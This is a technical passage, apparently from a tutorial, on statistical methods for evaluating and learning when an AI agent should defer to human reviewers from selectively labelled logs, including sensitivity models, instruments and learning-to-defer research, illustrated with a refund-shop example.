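An operator with a fixed threshold can start with the methods that assume least and add assumptions only if the decision depends on them.

1. Work out q, the share of cases in which the new rule makes a choice never tried before, and calculate the worst-case range. If the new rule would be acceptable at both ends, or unacceptable at both, the operator needs nothing else.

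2. Search the log for accidental variation, such as an earlier threshold or an outage that let high-scoring actions through. Each such period can fill in part of the gap, provided that it resembles the present.

3. For a small move of the threshold, compare cases on either side of it. This takes a score that nobody can manipulate and usually a thousand or more cases close to the threshold. The result is no basis for a large move.

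4. For a large move, calculate how fast the error rate would have to change before the decision flipped. If people who know the cases can rule out such a change, the operator can act on the bounds. A model's predictions for the missing cases can serve as a best guess within them, but should not replace them.

5. Use experts' refusals as labels only where many reviewers agree independently and there is a reason to think they are right. An audit of even 50 such refusals would be a better check on a shared mistake than more agreement.

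6. If the answer still depends on an assumption that nobody can defend, run a small experiment. Suppose the shop executes 100 randomly chosen high-risk refunds. This would cost about $300 more than reviewing them, and the range for executing everything would shrink from 20 points to about 3, running from 4.0% to 7.2%. When a single wrong action could do serious and permanent harm, the operator should leave the threshold where it is and test the agent in a sandbox instead.

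## Allowing for information the reviewer saw and the log lacks

Weighting the refund log was safe because the choice between executing and deferring was random. If people make that choice using facts missing from the log, weighting can give misleading results even when every risk band contains plenty of executed and deferred cases.

### How weighting can reverse the ranking

Suppose the shop has supervisors choose which high-risk refunds to review, instead of choosing them at random, but keeps the random draw for the low-risk band. A supervisor reads the customer's message and sends the refund for review unless the claim sounds genuine. The log records the risk band, the choice and the outcome, but not the message. The supervisors send 1,800 of the 2,000 high-risk refunds for review, so the recorded probability of deferral is still 90%.

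| Agent's errors on high-risk refunds | 200 executed | 1,800 deferred | All 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 40 (20%) | 360 (20%), unseen | 400 (20%) |
| Supervisors who read messages | 16 (8%) | 384 (21.3%), unseen | 400 (20%) |

The agent is no better than before, but the supervisors have stopped most of its mistakes. Weighting with the recorded probabilities gives the following total for executing everything:

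152/0.95 + 16/0.10 = 160 + 160 = 320 errors

That is an estimated error rate of 3.2% for executing everything, below the 3.6% for deferring exactly the high-risk refunds. (Reviewers still err in 10% of high-risk cases, whichever ones they get.) The true rate for executing everything is 5.6%, so the estimate reverses the ranking. With the cost of reviews included, ending deferral would appear to save $6,000 but would actually cost $6,000 more.

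The earlier refinements of weighting do not help. The doubly robust estimate is also 320, because an outcome model fitted to the executed refunds gives the same 8%. The usual 95% interval, 2.4% to 4.0%, excludes the true value. More data would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The apparent lead of 0.4 percentage points is well within the margin of error with 10,000 refunds, so a careful analyst would hesitate, but with 100,000 the margin would shrink to about 0.3 points and the lead would look statistically significant.

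The estimate fails because the weight of 10 is wrong for every executed refund. The supervisors let 16 of the 400 wrong proposals run, or 4%, so each observed error should count 25 times. They let 184 of the 1,600 right proposals run, or 11.5%, so each of those should count 8.7 times. The shop can't calculate these weights, because it doesn't know how many of the deferred proposals were wrong.

### Limiting how much the hidden information can matter

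An analyst who can't rule out hidden information may still be able to limit its influence. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, does this with a single number. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, state it in terms of odds. The odds of deferral are the probability of deferring divided by the probability of executing, so 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Let d₀(x) be the recorded probability of deferral and d₀(x, u) the probability once the hidden information u is also known. The model assumes that

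1/Λ ≤ [ d₀(x, u) / (1 − d₀(x, u)) ] / [ d₀(x) / (1 − d₀(x)) ] ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, the hidden information has no effect on who gets the case. If Λ is 2, the true odds of deferral in the high-risk band can be between 4.5 to 1 and 18 to 1, which is a probability between 82% and 95%. The analyst doesn't have to say what the hidden information is or how the supervisors used it.

A limit on the choices implies a limit on the missing outcomes. By Bayes' rule,

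(error rate in deferred cases) / (error rate in executed cases) = (odds of deferral when the proposal is wrong) / (recorded odds of deferral)

The right-hand side is between 1/Λ and Λ, so the agent's unseen error rate on deferred refunds in the high-risk band is between 8%/Λ and 8% × Λ. For Λ above 11.5, a similar condition on the correct proposals gives a tighter upper limit. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) uses the same limits, derived from a related model by Paul Rosenbaum.

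The shop estimates 160 errors in the low-risk band and observed 16 in the high-risk band. The 1,800 deferred refunds add 144 errors if Λ is 1, so the total for executing everything has a lower limit of 176 + 144/Λ and an upper limit of 176 + 144 · Λ.

| Λ | Agent's error rate on deferred high-risk refunds | Errors if every refund runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 320 |
| 1.25 | 6.4% to 10% | 291 to 356 |
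| 1.5 | 5.3% to 12% | 272 to 392 |
| 2 | 4% to 16% | 248 to 464 |
| 3 | 2.7% to 24% | 224 to 608 |
| 5 | 1.6% to 40% | 205 to 896 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 176 to 1,976 |

The last row is the worst-case range from the previous section. In this example the true odds of deferral for a wrong proposal are 384 to 16, or 24 to 1, which is 2.67 times the recorded odds. An analyst who chose Λ = 2 would get a range that excludes the true total of 560.

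Some methods give wider ranges than the assumption requires. Dorn and Guo show this for an influential procedure by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, which lets each weight vary separately within its limits. The procedure does not require the corrected weights of the executed refunds in a band to add up to the number of refunds in that band. With Λ = 2, it would raise the weight of each of the 16 errors to 19 and lower the weight of each of the 184 correct refunds to 5.5. The weights would then add up to 1,316 instead of 2,000, and the highest possible error rate in the band would be 23% instead of 15%. An operator could mistake the extra width for real sensitivity to information missing from the log.

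A single Λ can also make the analysis too pessimistic because it has to cover every kind of case. If supervisors are excellent at spotting false jewellery claims but no better than chance at anything else, Λ has to be large enough for jewellery claims, and the same value then applies to all refunds. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) reports this criticism and proposes limiting the average influence of hidden information instead. An analyst can also choose a separate Λ for each category of refund, if people who know the work can say where supervisors see information that the log lacks.

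### Reporting the value at which the decision changes

Nobody can read the right Λ off the log. It is therefore more useful to report the value at which the decision would change. Executing everything could match the 360 errors of selective deferral once

176 + 144 · Λ = 360, so Λ = 1.28

This factor raises the odds of deferral for a wrong proposal from 9:1 to 11.5:1, which raises the probability from 90% to 92%. The apparent advantage of executing everything therefore disappears if the supervisors pull 92% of the wrong proposals. Supervisors who read every message almost certainly pull more than that, and in the example they pull 96%.

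Including the cost of reviews raises the value to 1.83, which corresponds to pulling 94% of the wrong proposals. Both values are slightly too high because the calculation treats the reviewers' error rate on the 200 executed refunds as known. Reviewers never handled those refunds, and hidden information could make them easier than the rest. Allowing for this lowers the two values to 1.25 and 1.77.

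Chance also affects the result. If there had been 14 errors among the 200 executed refunds instead of 16, the first value would be 1.48, and with 18 it would be 1.12. A report should therefore give a confidence interval along with the value.

The recorded facts give a sense of how much unrecorded information could matter. The odds of deferral are 0.28 to 1 over the whole log and 9 to 1 in the high-risk band, so knowing that a case is in that band multiplies the odds by about 32. If the risk score has that large an effect, it would be strange for the customer's own words to change the odds by a factor of less than 1.28. The comparison is rough because the shop built its rule around the score.

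Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, prefer to limit the outcomes directly, by bounding how far the error rate in the unobserved cases can differ from the rate in observed cases with the same recorded facts. They do so because people find it hard to say how hidden facts swayed the past decisions of judges, doctors or managers. A fraud expert at the shop might have no view on the odds of deferral but a good idea whether the agent would err twice or five times as often on the refunds that supervisors pulled as on the others. For error rates as low as these, the two approaches lead to the same factor.

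Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded about a third, and it could not observe whether the other applicants would have defaulted. Its data also don't show when an applicant turned down an offer because a competitor made a better one. Among funded loans, the mean squared error of a benchmark credit score was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. The researchers then allowed unfunded applicants to be more likely to default, by up to a chosen factor, than funded ones with the same recorded facts. They could still conclude that the income groups differed until the factor reached 1.69, which they call the "breakdown" level. The area under the ROC curve, another measure of accuracy, hardly differed between the groups even before this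 adjustment, so the result depended on the choice of measure as well as on the hidden information.

The same framework can use a second signal that exists for every case. Suppose the shop has a language-model judge that agrees with the real outcome on 95% of the executed high-risk refunds and flags 18% of the deferred ones. If it is also right 95% of the time on the deferred refunds, the agent's error rate there must be within 5 points of 18%, or between 13% and 23%. Executing everything would then cause 410 to 590 errors, which is more than 360. But the judge may well be less accurate on deferred refunds, because the supervisors pulled them over something in the messages, and a judge without access to the messages will not detect it.

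### Supervisors with different deferral rates

If supervisors differ in strictness and the shop assigns cases to them at random, one supervisor might have allowed a refund that another pulled. Kleinberg et al. and Lakkaraju et al. used such differences between bail judges to evaluate predictions. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) analyse the idea formally in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. They treat the assigned decision-maker as an instrument, which is something that affects the decision but has no other connection to the outcome.

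Suppose two supervisors each receive 1,000 of the high-risk refunds at random. The strict one lets 40 run, with 1 error, and the lenient one lets 160 run, with 15 errors. Because both received a random half, the agent's error rate over all 1,000 proposals should be the same for each, apart from chance. The lenient supervisor's cases contain at least 15 wrong proposals and at most 15 + 840 = 855. The strict supervisor's contain at least 1 and at most 961. Both ranges apply to the same rate, so it must lie between 1.5% and 85.5%. In general,

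max over z of P(executed and wrong | z) ≤ error rate ≤ min over z of [ P(executed and wrong | z) + P(deferred | z) ]

where z is the supervisor. Chen and colleagues prove that without further assumptions nobody can narrow this range.

For this shop the gain is small, since the range without any instrument is 0.8% to 90.8%. The range is never wider than the lowest deferral rate among the supervisors, so one very lenient supervisor narrows it more than many moderately different ones. If one supervisor let 900 of 1,000 high-risk refunds run, and 160 of those were errors, the range would be 16% to 26%. That would show that the agent does worse than reviewers, whose errors and time together cost as much as a 14% error rate.

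A formula can also turn the differences between supervisors into a single estimate. It divides the extra errors under the lenient supervisor by the extra executions:

(15 − 1) / (160 − 40) = 11.7%

This estimate is closer to the true 20% than the 8% in the log, but it is below 14%, so the shop would still wrongly end deferral. The formula measures the error rate in cases where the two supervisors differ. Both pull the refunds with the most suspicious messages, so those refunds hardly affect the estimate.

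The formula gives the right answer for all refunds only under an assumption called no unmeasured common effect modifiers. It requires that the hidden facts which make the supervisors differ more on some cases than on others have no correlation with the risk of error. Chen and colleagues list three situations in which this holds:

- The log contains everything that helps to predict the outcome.
- The hidden facts that affect the decision are independent of those that affect the outcome.
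- A hidden fact changes every supervisor's probability of deferral by the same number of percentage points.

Chen and colleagues consider the restrictions needed for a single estimate often implausible and recommend using the range. They tested both approaches on 10,459 home-loan applications with known repayment, hiding some of the outcomes according to the choices of ten simulated loan officers. Classifiers trained with the range were more accurate than those trained with the single estimate, even when the assumption behind the estimate held. They suggest this is because the single estimate involves dividing one estimated quantity by another, which makes it unstable. The simulated officers received their cases at random, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with a real team.

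In a team that supervises agents, the assignment of cases stops being random if supervisors pick cases from a shared queue, if the night shift gets customers from another continent, or if the strictest supervisor gets the hardest cases. Recording the shift and the type of case can correct some of these problems, because the assignment only needs to be random among cases with the same recorded facts.

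The supervisor must also affect the outcome only through the choice to execute or defer. A supervisor who edits the agent's instructions, or whose corrections remain in the agent's memory, changes what the agent proposes. The agent's error rate would then differ between supervisors even if they all let every proposal run.

Unlike bail and lending, deferral has the added difficulty that the human's outcome is also missing in some cases. If the supervisor who pulls a refund also settles it, differences between supervisors reflect both their strictness and their skill at settling refunds. Those differences can then help estimate how the agent would have done, but not how humans would have done. Sending all pulled cases to a common pool of reviewers avoids this problem.

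Many studies of judges and doctors also assume monotonicity, which here means that a stricter supervisor pulls everything a more lenient one would, and more. Rambachan and colleagues consider this particularly unlikely when the instrument is the random assignment of decision-makers. For example, one supervisor may distrust new customers while another distrusts large sums, so the stricter of the two might let through something the other would pull. The range above doesn't need this assumption.

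### Facts that predict the outcome but not the choice

An instrument changes the choice without affecting the outcome. Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-Sided Feedback*, use the reverse, called a shadow variable. This is a recorded fact that helps to predict the outcome but doesn't help to predict the choice once the outcome and the other recorded facts are taken into account.

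The refund log might contain such a fact. Suppose the shop ships from two warehouses, and the agent errs more often on refunds for orders from the first because that warehouse's stock records are unreliable. The supervisors don't see the stock records or which warehouse shipped the order.

| High-risk refunds | All proposals | Executed and right | Executed and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warehouse | 900 | 69 | 12 |
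| Second warehouse | 1,100 | 115 | 4 |

Let a be the number of proposals that each executed right one represents, and b the number that each executed wrong one represents. If the supervisors' choices depend on whether a proposal is right but not on the warehouse, a and b are the same in both rows:

69a + 12b = 900
115a + 4b = 1,100

The solution is a = 8.7 and b = 25. The 16 observed errors therefore represent 400 errors, the true number, even though the shop has never seen the messages.

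The method works here because the two warehouses have different error rates. If the rates were equal, the equations would not determine a and b. Chu and colleagues call the general form of this requirement completeness. The shadow variable must vary enough with the outcome that only one set of choice probabilities fits the data. The estimate is also sensitive to chance. Two more errors among the executed refunds from the second warehouse would raise it from 400 to 493, and two fewer would lower it to 325.

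Chu and colleagues developed the method for one-sided feedback like the file-deleting agent's, where only executing produces an outcome. They count a rejected loan as a gain of zero, so the value of a rule is the average gain from the loans it approves. Their estimator was nearly unbiased in simulations where hidden information affected approval. For outcomes of 0 or 1 and a rule that approves at random, the doubly robust estimator had a bias of about 0.017 with both 1,000 and 2,000 cases. But it varied less between samples, so with 1,000 cases its total error was only slightly larger than theirs (0.020 compared with 0.017). The advantage of their estimator grows with the size of the log.

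The simulations included a valid shadow variable by design. For data on 42,777 customers of a lending app, the researchers used an applicant's number of social connections as the shadow variable, after a test found no significant evidence against its validity. The learned rules scored best, but the researchers computed the scores with their own estimator, so an invalid shadow variable would have distorted both the rules and the scores. In the shop, the warehouse would stop being a valid shadow variable if customers served by the unreliable warehouse complained about it in their messages and the supervisors reacted to the complaints.

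### Improvements that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

Some decisions don't depend on the hidden information. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether an existing algorithm could be replaced by one that is more accurate for two groups of people and no less fair. They let the missing outcomes take any value, then fill in each one so that the existing algorithm's decision counts as correct. If an alternative still does better even then, they can construct a single algorithm that makes fewer errors in both groups whatever the missing outcomes are, without widening the gap between the groups' chances of receiving a given decision.

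Suppose the file-deleting agent's monitor labels all deletions of old drafts as harmful, but users let 90% of them run anyway, and 80% of those turn out to be harmless. Then at least 72% of the proposed deletions are harmless, even if every refused one would have done damage. If only accuracy matters, a monitor that labels them all harmless is better, because it is wrong at most 28% of the time and the existing one is wrong at least 72% of the time.

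The result applies to binary outcomes and weights all errors equally. It also requires some observed outcomes of both values for every kind of case. It concerns label accuracy, whereas a deferral rule also depends on how well humans handle the cases. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its authors are still working on applications to data.

### When an automated gate removes the problem

The supervisors biased the log because they decided with facts that it lacked. A gate that decides from logged inputs alone can't do this. Liu and colleagues describe a sufficient mechanism, in which a program computes a probability from the recorded facts and compares it with an independent random number. The true odds of deferral then equal the recorded odds, whatever else is true of the case, so Λ is exactly 1. The original refund log was of this kind, since its reviewers saw the messages only after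 the draw. (A strict threshold has no hidden information either, but it leaves no overlap.)

Weighting works without the message even if the monitor reads it, as long as the program logs the resulting probability of deferral, because the message could affect the gate's choice only through that probability. But if the log keeps only a rounded score, or an analyst recomputes the scores with a newer monitor, the original score becomes hidden information.

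When people can override the gate, the final choices can again depend on information the log lacks. Suppose the random draw selects 200 high-risk refunds to run, supervisors stop 20 of them after reading the messages, and the other 180 run with 30 errors. An analyst who sees only the final choices would calculate a 9% chance of execution and estimate 333 errors in the band instead of the actual 400. If the log also contains the original draw, the analyst can use it as an instrument. The 200 selected refunds are still a random sample, and they contain between 30 and 50 wrong proposals, depending on how many of the 20 stopped refunds were wrong. The agent's error rate is therefore between 15% and 25%, ignoring sampling error, and even the lower limit is above the 14% break-even rate for reviews. The width of the range equals the share of selected refunds that the supervisors stopped, so a few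 overrides add little uncertainty as long as the log records them.

Context that the log omits can have the same effect without any human involvement. An agent that can ask for help decides whether to defer using everything in its context, which may include search results, earlier messages and notes in its memory. If the log keeps only the proposed action and a risk score, the agent's requests, like the supervisors' choices, may depend on information the log lacks. The operator can distinguish these requests from the gate's random deferrals by recording who or what triggered each deferral.

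Changes to the monitor's prompt are easy to overlook because each version may be fully automated. Suppose the shop executes 200 of 1,000 high-risk refunds at random, and 20 are errors. Then a wave of fraud begins, and the prompt is made stricter. The shop executes 50 of the next 1,000 at random, and 15 are errors. Dividing each period's errors by its execution probability gives an estimate of 20/0.20 + 15/0.05 = 400 errors among all 2,000 proposed refunds. If the log doesn't record the prompt version, the analyst sees 35 errors among 250 executed refunds and estimates 35/0.125 = 280. This estimate is too low because the prompt became stricter just as the agent's proposals became riskier, even though the choice was random within each period.

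## Training a deferral rule from past decisions

An operator can use a log to train a deferral rule as well as to evaluate one. If the agent is fixed, the operator only has to learn when to defer. Training the agent too lets it and the rule adapt to each other, and the agent can specialise in the cases that humans handle badly or at high cost. This can give better results, but it requires a more informative log.

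### Learning only when to defer

With a fixed agent, the operator first estimates how much each logged case would gain from deferral:

bᵢ = L̂_agent(xᵢ) − L̂_human(xᵢ) − c

The hats mark estimates, such as the error rates in each risk band. Each case then becomes a training example for an ordinary classifier. Its label is "defer" if bᵢ is positive and "execute" if bᵢ is negative. Its weight is the size of bᵢ, because that is what a wrong choice would cost. The classifier looks for the rule d that minimises

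Σᵢ |bᵢ| · 1[ d(xᵢ) ≠ labelᵢ ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the rule disagrees with the label and 0 if it agrees. This sum is the rule's estimated loss minus the estimated loss of the best choice in every case, so the rule that minimises the sum also minimises the estimated loss.

In the refund shop, bᵢ is 0.20 − 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 errors for a high-risk refund and 0.02 − 0.05 − 0.04 = −0.07 for a low-risk one. The classifier gets 2,000 examples labeled "defer" with a weight of 0.06, and 8,000 labeled "execute" with a weight of 0.07.

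The weights matter most when different cases have the same inputs to the rule. Suppose 100 refunds have identical inputs, but executing saves $1 on each of the 90 small ones and deferring saves $20 on each of the 10 large ones. An unweighted classifier would execute them all because 90 of the 100 labels are "execute", while a weighted one would defer them all because that saves $200 and gives up only $90.

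As reviews get more expensive, the weight of the high-risk refunds falls. It reaches zero at the break-even cost of $5, or 0.10 of an error, and above that the label changes to "execute". Near the break-even cost, choosing the wrong action costs little. If a review cost 0.09 of an error, deferring a high-risk refund would save only 0.01 of an error, so the case would have very little weight in training the classifier.

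Band averages can't show whether some high-risk refunds are safer than others. The shop can find out by adding the doubly robust correction, which uses each case's outcome.

| High-risk refund | Cases | Estimated benefit of deferring, in errors | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action ran and was wrong | 40 | 0.06 + 0.80/0.10 = 8.06 | Defer |
| Agent's action ran and was right | 160 | 0.06 − 0.20/0.10 = −1.94 | Execute |
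| Reviewer took the case and erred | 180 | 0.06 − 0.90/0.90 = −0.94 | Execute |
| Reviewer took the case and was right | 1,620 | 0.06 + 0.10/0.90 = 0.17 | Defer |

The benefits add up to 120 errors, which equals 2,000 × 0.06. Each label now carries very little information, but if the agent's errors are concentrated in jewellery claims, for example, a classifier with product type as an input can learn this. However, the 40 wrong refunds account for 30% of the total weight in the band, so the result depends heavily on a few cases.

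### Learning the agent's choices and the deferral rule together

The agent that does best alone is not always the best partner for a human. Suppose a shop gets 100 claims about damaged goods and 100 about late deliveries, and its agent uses a simple model that can't learn both well. The agent can get 80 of each right, or it can specialise and get 98 of the damage claims and 50 of the delivery claims right. Working alone, it should compromise, because it would get 160 claims right instead of 148. Now add reviewers who get 90 of each right and whose time costs as much as 4 errors per 100 claims, for a net score of 86 on each kind. With the compromise agent, the reviewers would handle every claim, and the team would score 172. With the specialised agent, they would handle only the late deliveries, and the team would score 184.

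Gao and colleagues studied this problem in a 2021 paper on human-AI collaboration with bandit feedback and again in their 2023 work on complementary policies. In the data they assume, humans made every past decision, and the log records the action and its reward. Gao and colleagues look for the agent and the deferral rule that maximise

Σᵢ [ d(xᵢ) · (rᵢ − c) + (1 − d(xᵢ)) · π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ) · rᵢ ]

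where aᵢ is the action the human took, rᵢ is its reward, π(aᵢ|xᵢ) is the agent's probability of taking that action, and π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ) is the human's. The first part needs no weight because the human's reward is always in the log. The second part uses inverse-propensity weighting, with π₀ as the propensity. People don't record their probabilities, so the researchers estimated π₀ with a separate model.

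They compared a two-stage method, which trains the agent first and then fits a deferral rule to it, with a joint method, which trains both at once. They turned labelled classification data into decisions so that they would know the reward of every possible action, which was 1 for choosing a correct label and 0 otherwise. In one dataset, five crowd workers had labelled passages from biomedical papers. The table shows total rewards on about 300 test passages.

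| Cost of asking a human | Humans alone | Agent alone | Two-stage | Joint | Joint, choosing among workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 | 270.4 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 231.3 | 237.5 | 257.3 |
| 0.10 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 | 245.2 |
| 0.30 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 | 229.8 |

Joint training helped most at a cost of 0.10, where the humans and the agent were fairly evenly matched. The 2.2-point gain over humans at a cost of 0.05 is less convincing, because the joint method's score rose by another 2.2 points when the cost doubled. A higher cost can't improve the best possible result, so random variation in training is probably at least as large as the gain.

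Choosing among workers brought a much larger gain, and the trained rule sent nothing to the least accurate worker, who was right 64% of the time. But the best worker was right 93% of the time, and sending that person every passage would have earned about 279 at no cost, more than any of the trained systems did.

On image data with simulated human decision-makers, the joint method earned a reward of 423, compared with 379 for the two-stage method, 376 for the agent alone and 341 for the humans. In these tests, the classification problems and some of the human answers are real, but the rewards and the cost of asking are synthetic.

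Weighting fails when humans always take the same action on some kind of case. For problems with two actions and two possible rewards, Gao and colleagues assume that the action nobody took would have earned the lower reward. They prove that the resulting bias is at most the loss from the humans' mistakes in those cases. The assumption was reasonable for posts that might contain hate speech. Annotators earned an average of 0.478 out of a possible 0.5 where a model of their decisions gave their choice a probability above 99%, compared with 0.038 where that probability was 50% to 60%.

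Filling in rewards this way raised the joint system's total from 85 to 146 when half the posts served as training data. The agent alone reached 152 with the same filled-in rewards, so the improvement came from better training of the agent, not from the humans' help.

### When the human's choices reflect hidden information

Even with a random gate, joint learning can be biased if reviewers used information that the agent doesn't have. In the refund log, cases went to reviewers at random, but the reviewers read the customer's message before deciding whether to pay or refuse. An agent trained on those decisions without the messages would learn that paying usually turns out well, because reviewers paid mostly when the message was convincing.

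*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2025) gives a small example. In half of all cases, acting brings a gain of 2 and not acting brings nothing. In the other half, acting brings nothing and not acting brings 1. A human who can partly tell these cases apart makes the better choice 80% of the time, for an average gain of 1.2. Always acting would bring an average of 1.0. But acting was the better choice in 80% of the cases where the human acted, so the logged gain from acting averages 1.6. A method that ignores hidden information would take 1.6 as the gain from always acting and replace the human with that rule.

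ConfHAI uses the marginal sensitivity model to limit how wrong the propensities can be. It repeatedly finds the weights within those limits under which the new system performs worst, then adjusts the agent and the deferral rule to improve that result. In the example, the human's odds of acting differ from the recorded odds by a factor of 4. With the limit Λ set to 4, always acting could bring as little as 1.0, so the method leaves the cases to the human.

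Gao and Yin prove that if the new system still beats a chosen baseline under the worst weights, it is better than the baseline, given enough data. A similar result holds for the current human decisions. Both results require Λ to be large enough. In a simulation with a true Λ of about 12, ConfHAI outperformed the humans only when the assumed value was fairly close to the true one. A robust method without deferral almost never outperformed them.

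Their other tests are closer to real applications but still partly artificial. For home-equity loans, they simulated the loan officers and drew the losses at random. For stroke patients, they used fitted models to fill in the outcomes of treatments the patients never received. They also used the biomedical passages with real annotators, but created the hidden information by deleting cases with particular outcomes.

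Ghoummaid and Shalit, in *When to Act and When to Ask* (2024), turn the uncertainty into training costs instead. Their method, CARED, learns to choose between action 0, action 1 and deferral. For each action a, it uses the sensitivity model to estimate a lower limit Y⁻(x, a) and an upper limit Y⁺(x, a) on the average outcome, where higher is better. The cost of taking action a is the most that the other action could gain over it:

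C(x, a) = Y⁺(x, 1 − a) − Y⁻(x, a)

If the human expert took action aᵢ and the outcome was yᵢ, the cost of deferring is

C_defer = Y⁻(xᵢ, 1 − aᵢ) − yᵢ

Deferring has a low cost when the expert got a good outcome. Each choice's training weight is the highest of the three costs minus that choice's cost, and the classifier uses Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss. An "optimistic" version replaces Y⁻ with Y⁺ in the cost of deferring, which makes deferral less frequent.

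Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that if a case's own potential outcomes lie within the limits, the lowest-penalty choice is at least as good as both the expert's action and a simpler rule that defers whenever the limits leave open which action is better. This condition is hard to meet because the limits apply to averages. If an outcome is either 0 or 1, as with a refund error, limits of 4% and 16% contain neither possible value. The proof also uses yᵢ to pick the lowest-penalty choice, but yᵢ is unknown when a new case arrives. A separate result bounds the difference between the training loss and the loss on new cases.

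One test of CARED used data from a programme for premature infants, with real descriptions of the infants but simulated outcomes. The simulated expert always chose correctly in 59% of cases and repeated the original decisions in the rest. Across 1,000 versions of the data, CARED did best when it deferred about 60% of cases, which suggests that it had learned where the expert was reliable. In a simulation like Gao and Yin's, CARED beat the human at every assumed Λ from about 1 to 55.

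Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, object that a single noisy outcome has too much influence on the cost of deferring. Suppose the limits are 5 and 15 for action 0 and 8 and 18 for action 1, and the expert took action 1. The cost of deferring is 5 − 17 = −12 if the outcome was 17, but 5 − 9 = −4 if it was 9. Two cases with identical inputs therefore give the model quite different training signals.

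The effect is smaller than the example suggests. Action 0 has a cost of 13 and action 1 has a cost of 7, so deferral has the lowest cost with either outcome. The weight on deferral also rises linearly with yᵢ, so the noise averages out over many similar cases as long as deferral doesn't have the highest cost. The noise makes training less precise, which is a drawback with little data, but it doesn't consistently favour acting or deferring.

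CTLD, a method from Li and colleagues, removes yᵢ from the training target. It sets the target probability of deferral to the overlap of the two ranges divided by their combined width, which is 7/13 = 0.54 in the example. It derives the probabilities of the two actions from the midpoints of the ranges, 10 and 13, and makes them more even when the ranges are wide, which gives 0.39 and 0.61. CTLD then chooses the option with the highest probability, so a model that matched this target exactly would choose action 1, whereas CARED's costs favour deferral.

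This may help to explain why CTLD defers less. On 200 versions of the infant data, it deferred less than a third as often as CARED and still achieved better outcomes. Li and colleagues also prove that

regret of the trained rule − regret of the target's rule ≤ (U_max / √2) · √(R − R*)

where U_max is the largest combined width of the ranges, R is the expected training loss and R* is its lowest possible value. Training well therefore brings the rule close to the one that the target defines, but the result doesn't show that the target's rule is the best one.

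CTLD answers the objection about noise, but it discards information about how well the expert performed. CARED's yᵢ was a noisy measure of that performance, whereas CTLD compares the two ranges only with each other. A large overlap between them shows that the log has too little evidence to determine which action is better, but it doesn't show that the expert can tell. Replacing yᵢ with the expert's average outcome in similar cases would be a less drastic way to deal with the noise.

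The experiments don't settle which method is better. Li and colleagues report that CARED performs much worse when the assumed Λ is far from the true one, but Ghoummaid and Shalit found it robust in a simulation of the same design. Both methods assume that the human who receives deferred cases will decide as the humans in the log did, though Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge that introducing the system might change how experts behave. They suggest setting Λ so that the system defers as many cases as the staff can handle. This is practical, but Λ then no longer reflects how much hidden information there is.

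### Abstaining where good rules disagree

The method of Sawarni and colleagues doesn't try to measure the human's performance. It learns which of two actions to take and when to abstain, in four steps:

1. Split the log in half.
2. On the first half, find the rule with the best estimated result and all the rules that do nearly as well.
3. Change each of these rules so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
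4. On the second half, choose the changed rule with the best estimated result.

In these estimates, abstaining earns the average of the two actions' outcomes plus a fixed bonus p:

[Y(0) + Y(1)] / 2 + p

Abstaining earns what a coin toss between the actions would earn, plus a bonus p. If paying a certain kind of refund is right 52% of the time, refusing is right 48% of the time and p is 0.05, abstaining counts as right 55% of the time and is the best option.

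The bonus makes learning faster. Without it, the learner needs a great deal of data to choose between actions that are almost equally good. With it, the learner can abstain in those cases and come out ahead. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

[ D · log(n/D) + log(1/δ) ] / (p · n · κ²)

Here regret means the shortfall from the best rule that never abstains, n is the number of cases, D measures how complex the available rules are, and κ is the lowest propensity. Ten times as much data lowers this bound almost tenfold. Without the bonus, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so ten times as much data lowers it only about threefold. Halving the bonus doubles the bound. Poorer overlap also raises it, and lowering κ from 0.5 to 0.05 makes it 100 times as large.

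The guarantee applies to the assumed payoff from abstaining, but a reviewer's actual performance is unknown until someone measures it. If reviewers decide 95% of refunds correctly, the assumed payoff is too low, and the method would pay a refund when paying is right 80% of the time, even though a reviewer would do better. If reviewers are right only 45% of the time, abstaining in the 52% example does harm. The method also assumes that there is no hidden information. It is useful for finding cases where the log has too little evidence to identify the better action, but the operator still has to check whether a human would handle them well.

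### Missing human decisions

Even with a fixed agent, training a deferral rule requires the human decisions missing from the log. In 2023, Hemmer and colleagues trained a model of the human to predict such missing decisions, as Mozannar and Sontag had suggested, and used it to learn deferral from a limited number of expert predictions.

Such a model should supply probabilities instead of its best guess. Refund reviewers usually decide correctly, so the best guess for any one refund is that they would get it right. If the shop filled in that guess for every executed refund, it would count only 20 human errors in 8,000 low-risk cases, a rate of 0.25% compared with the agent's 2%. If reviews were free, the shop would then defer everything and make 600 errors instead of 360. The shop can avoid this mistake by counting 0.05 of an error for each low-risk refund that no reviewer saw.

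The probabilities are uncertain when reviewers have seen few cases. If they made one error in 20 cases of one kind, the 95% interval for their error rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The shop can draw several plausible rates from that range, train a rule with each, and check which cases change from "execute" to "defer". It should collect more reviews of those cases first.

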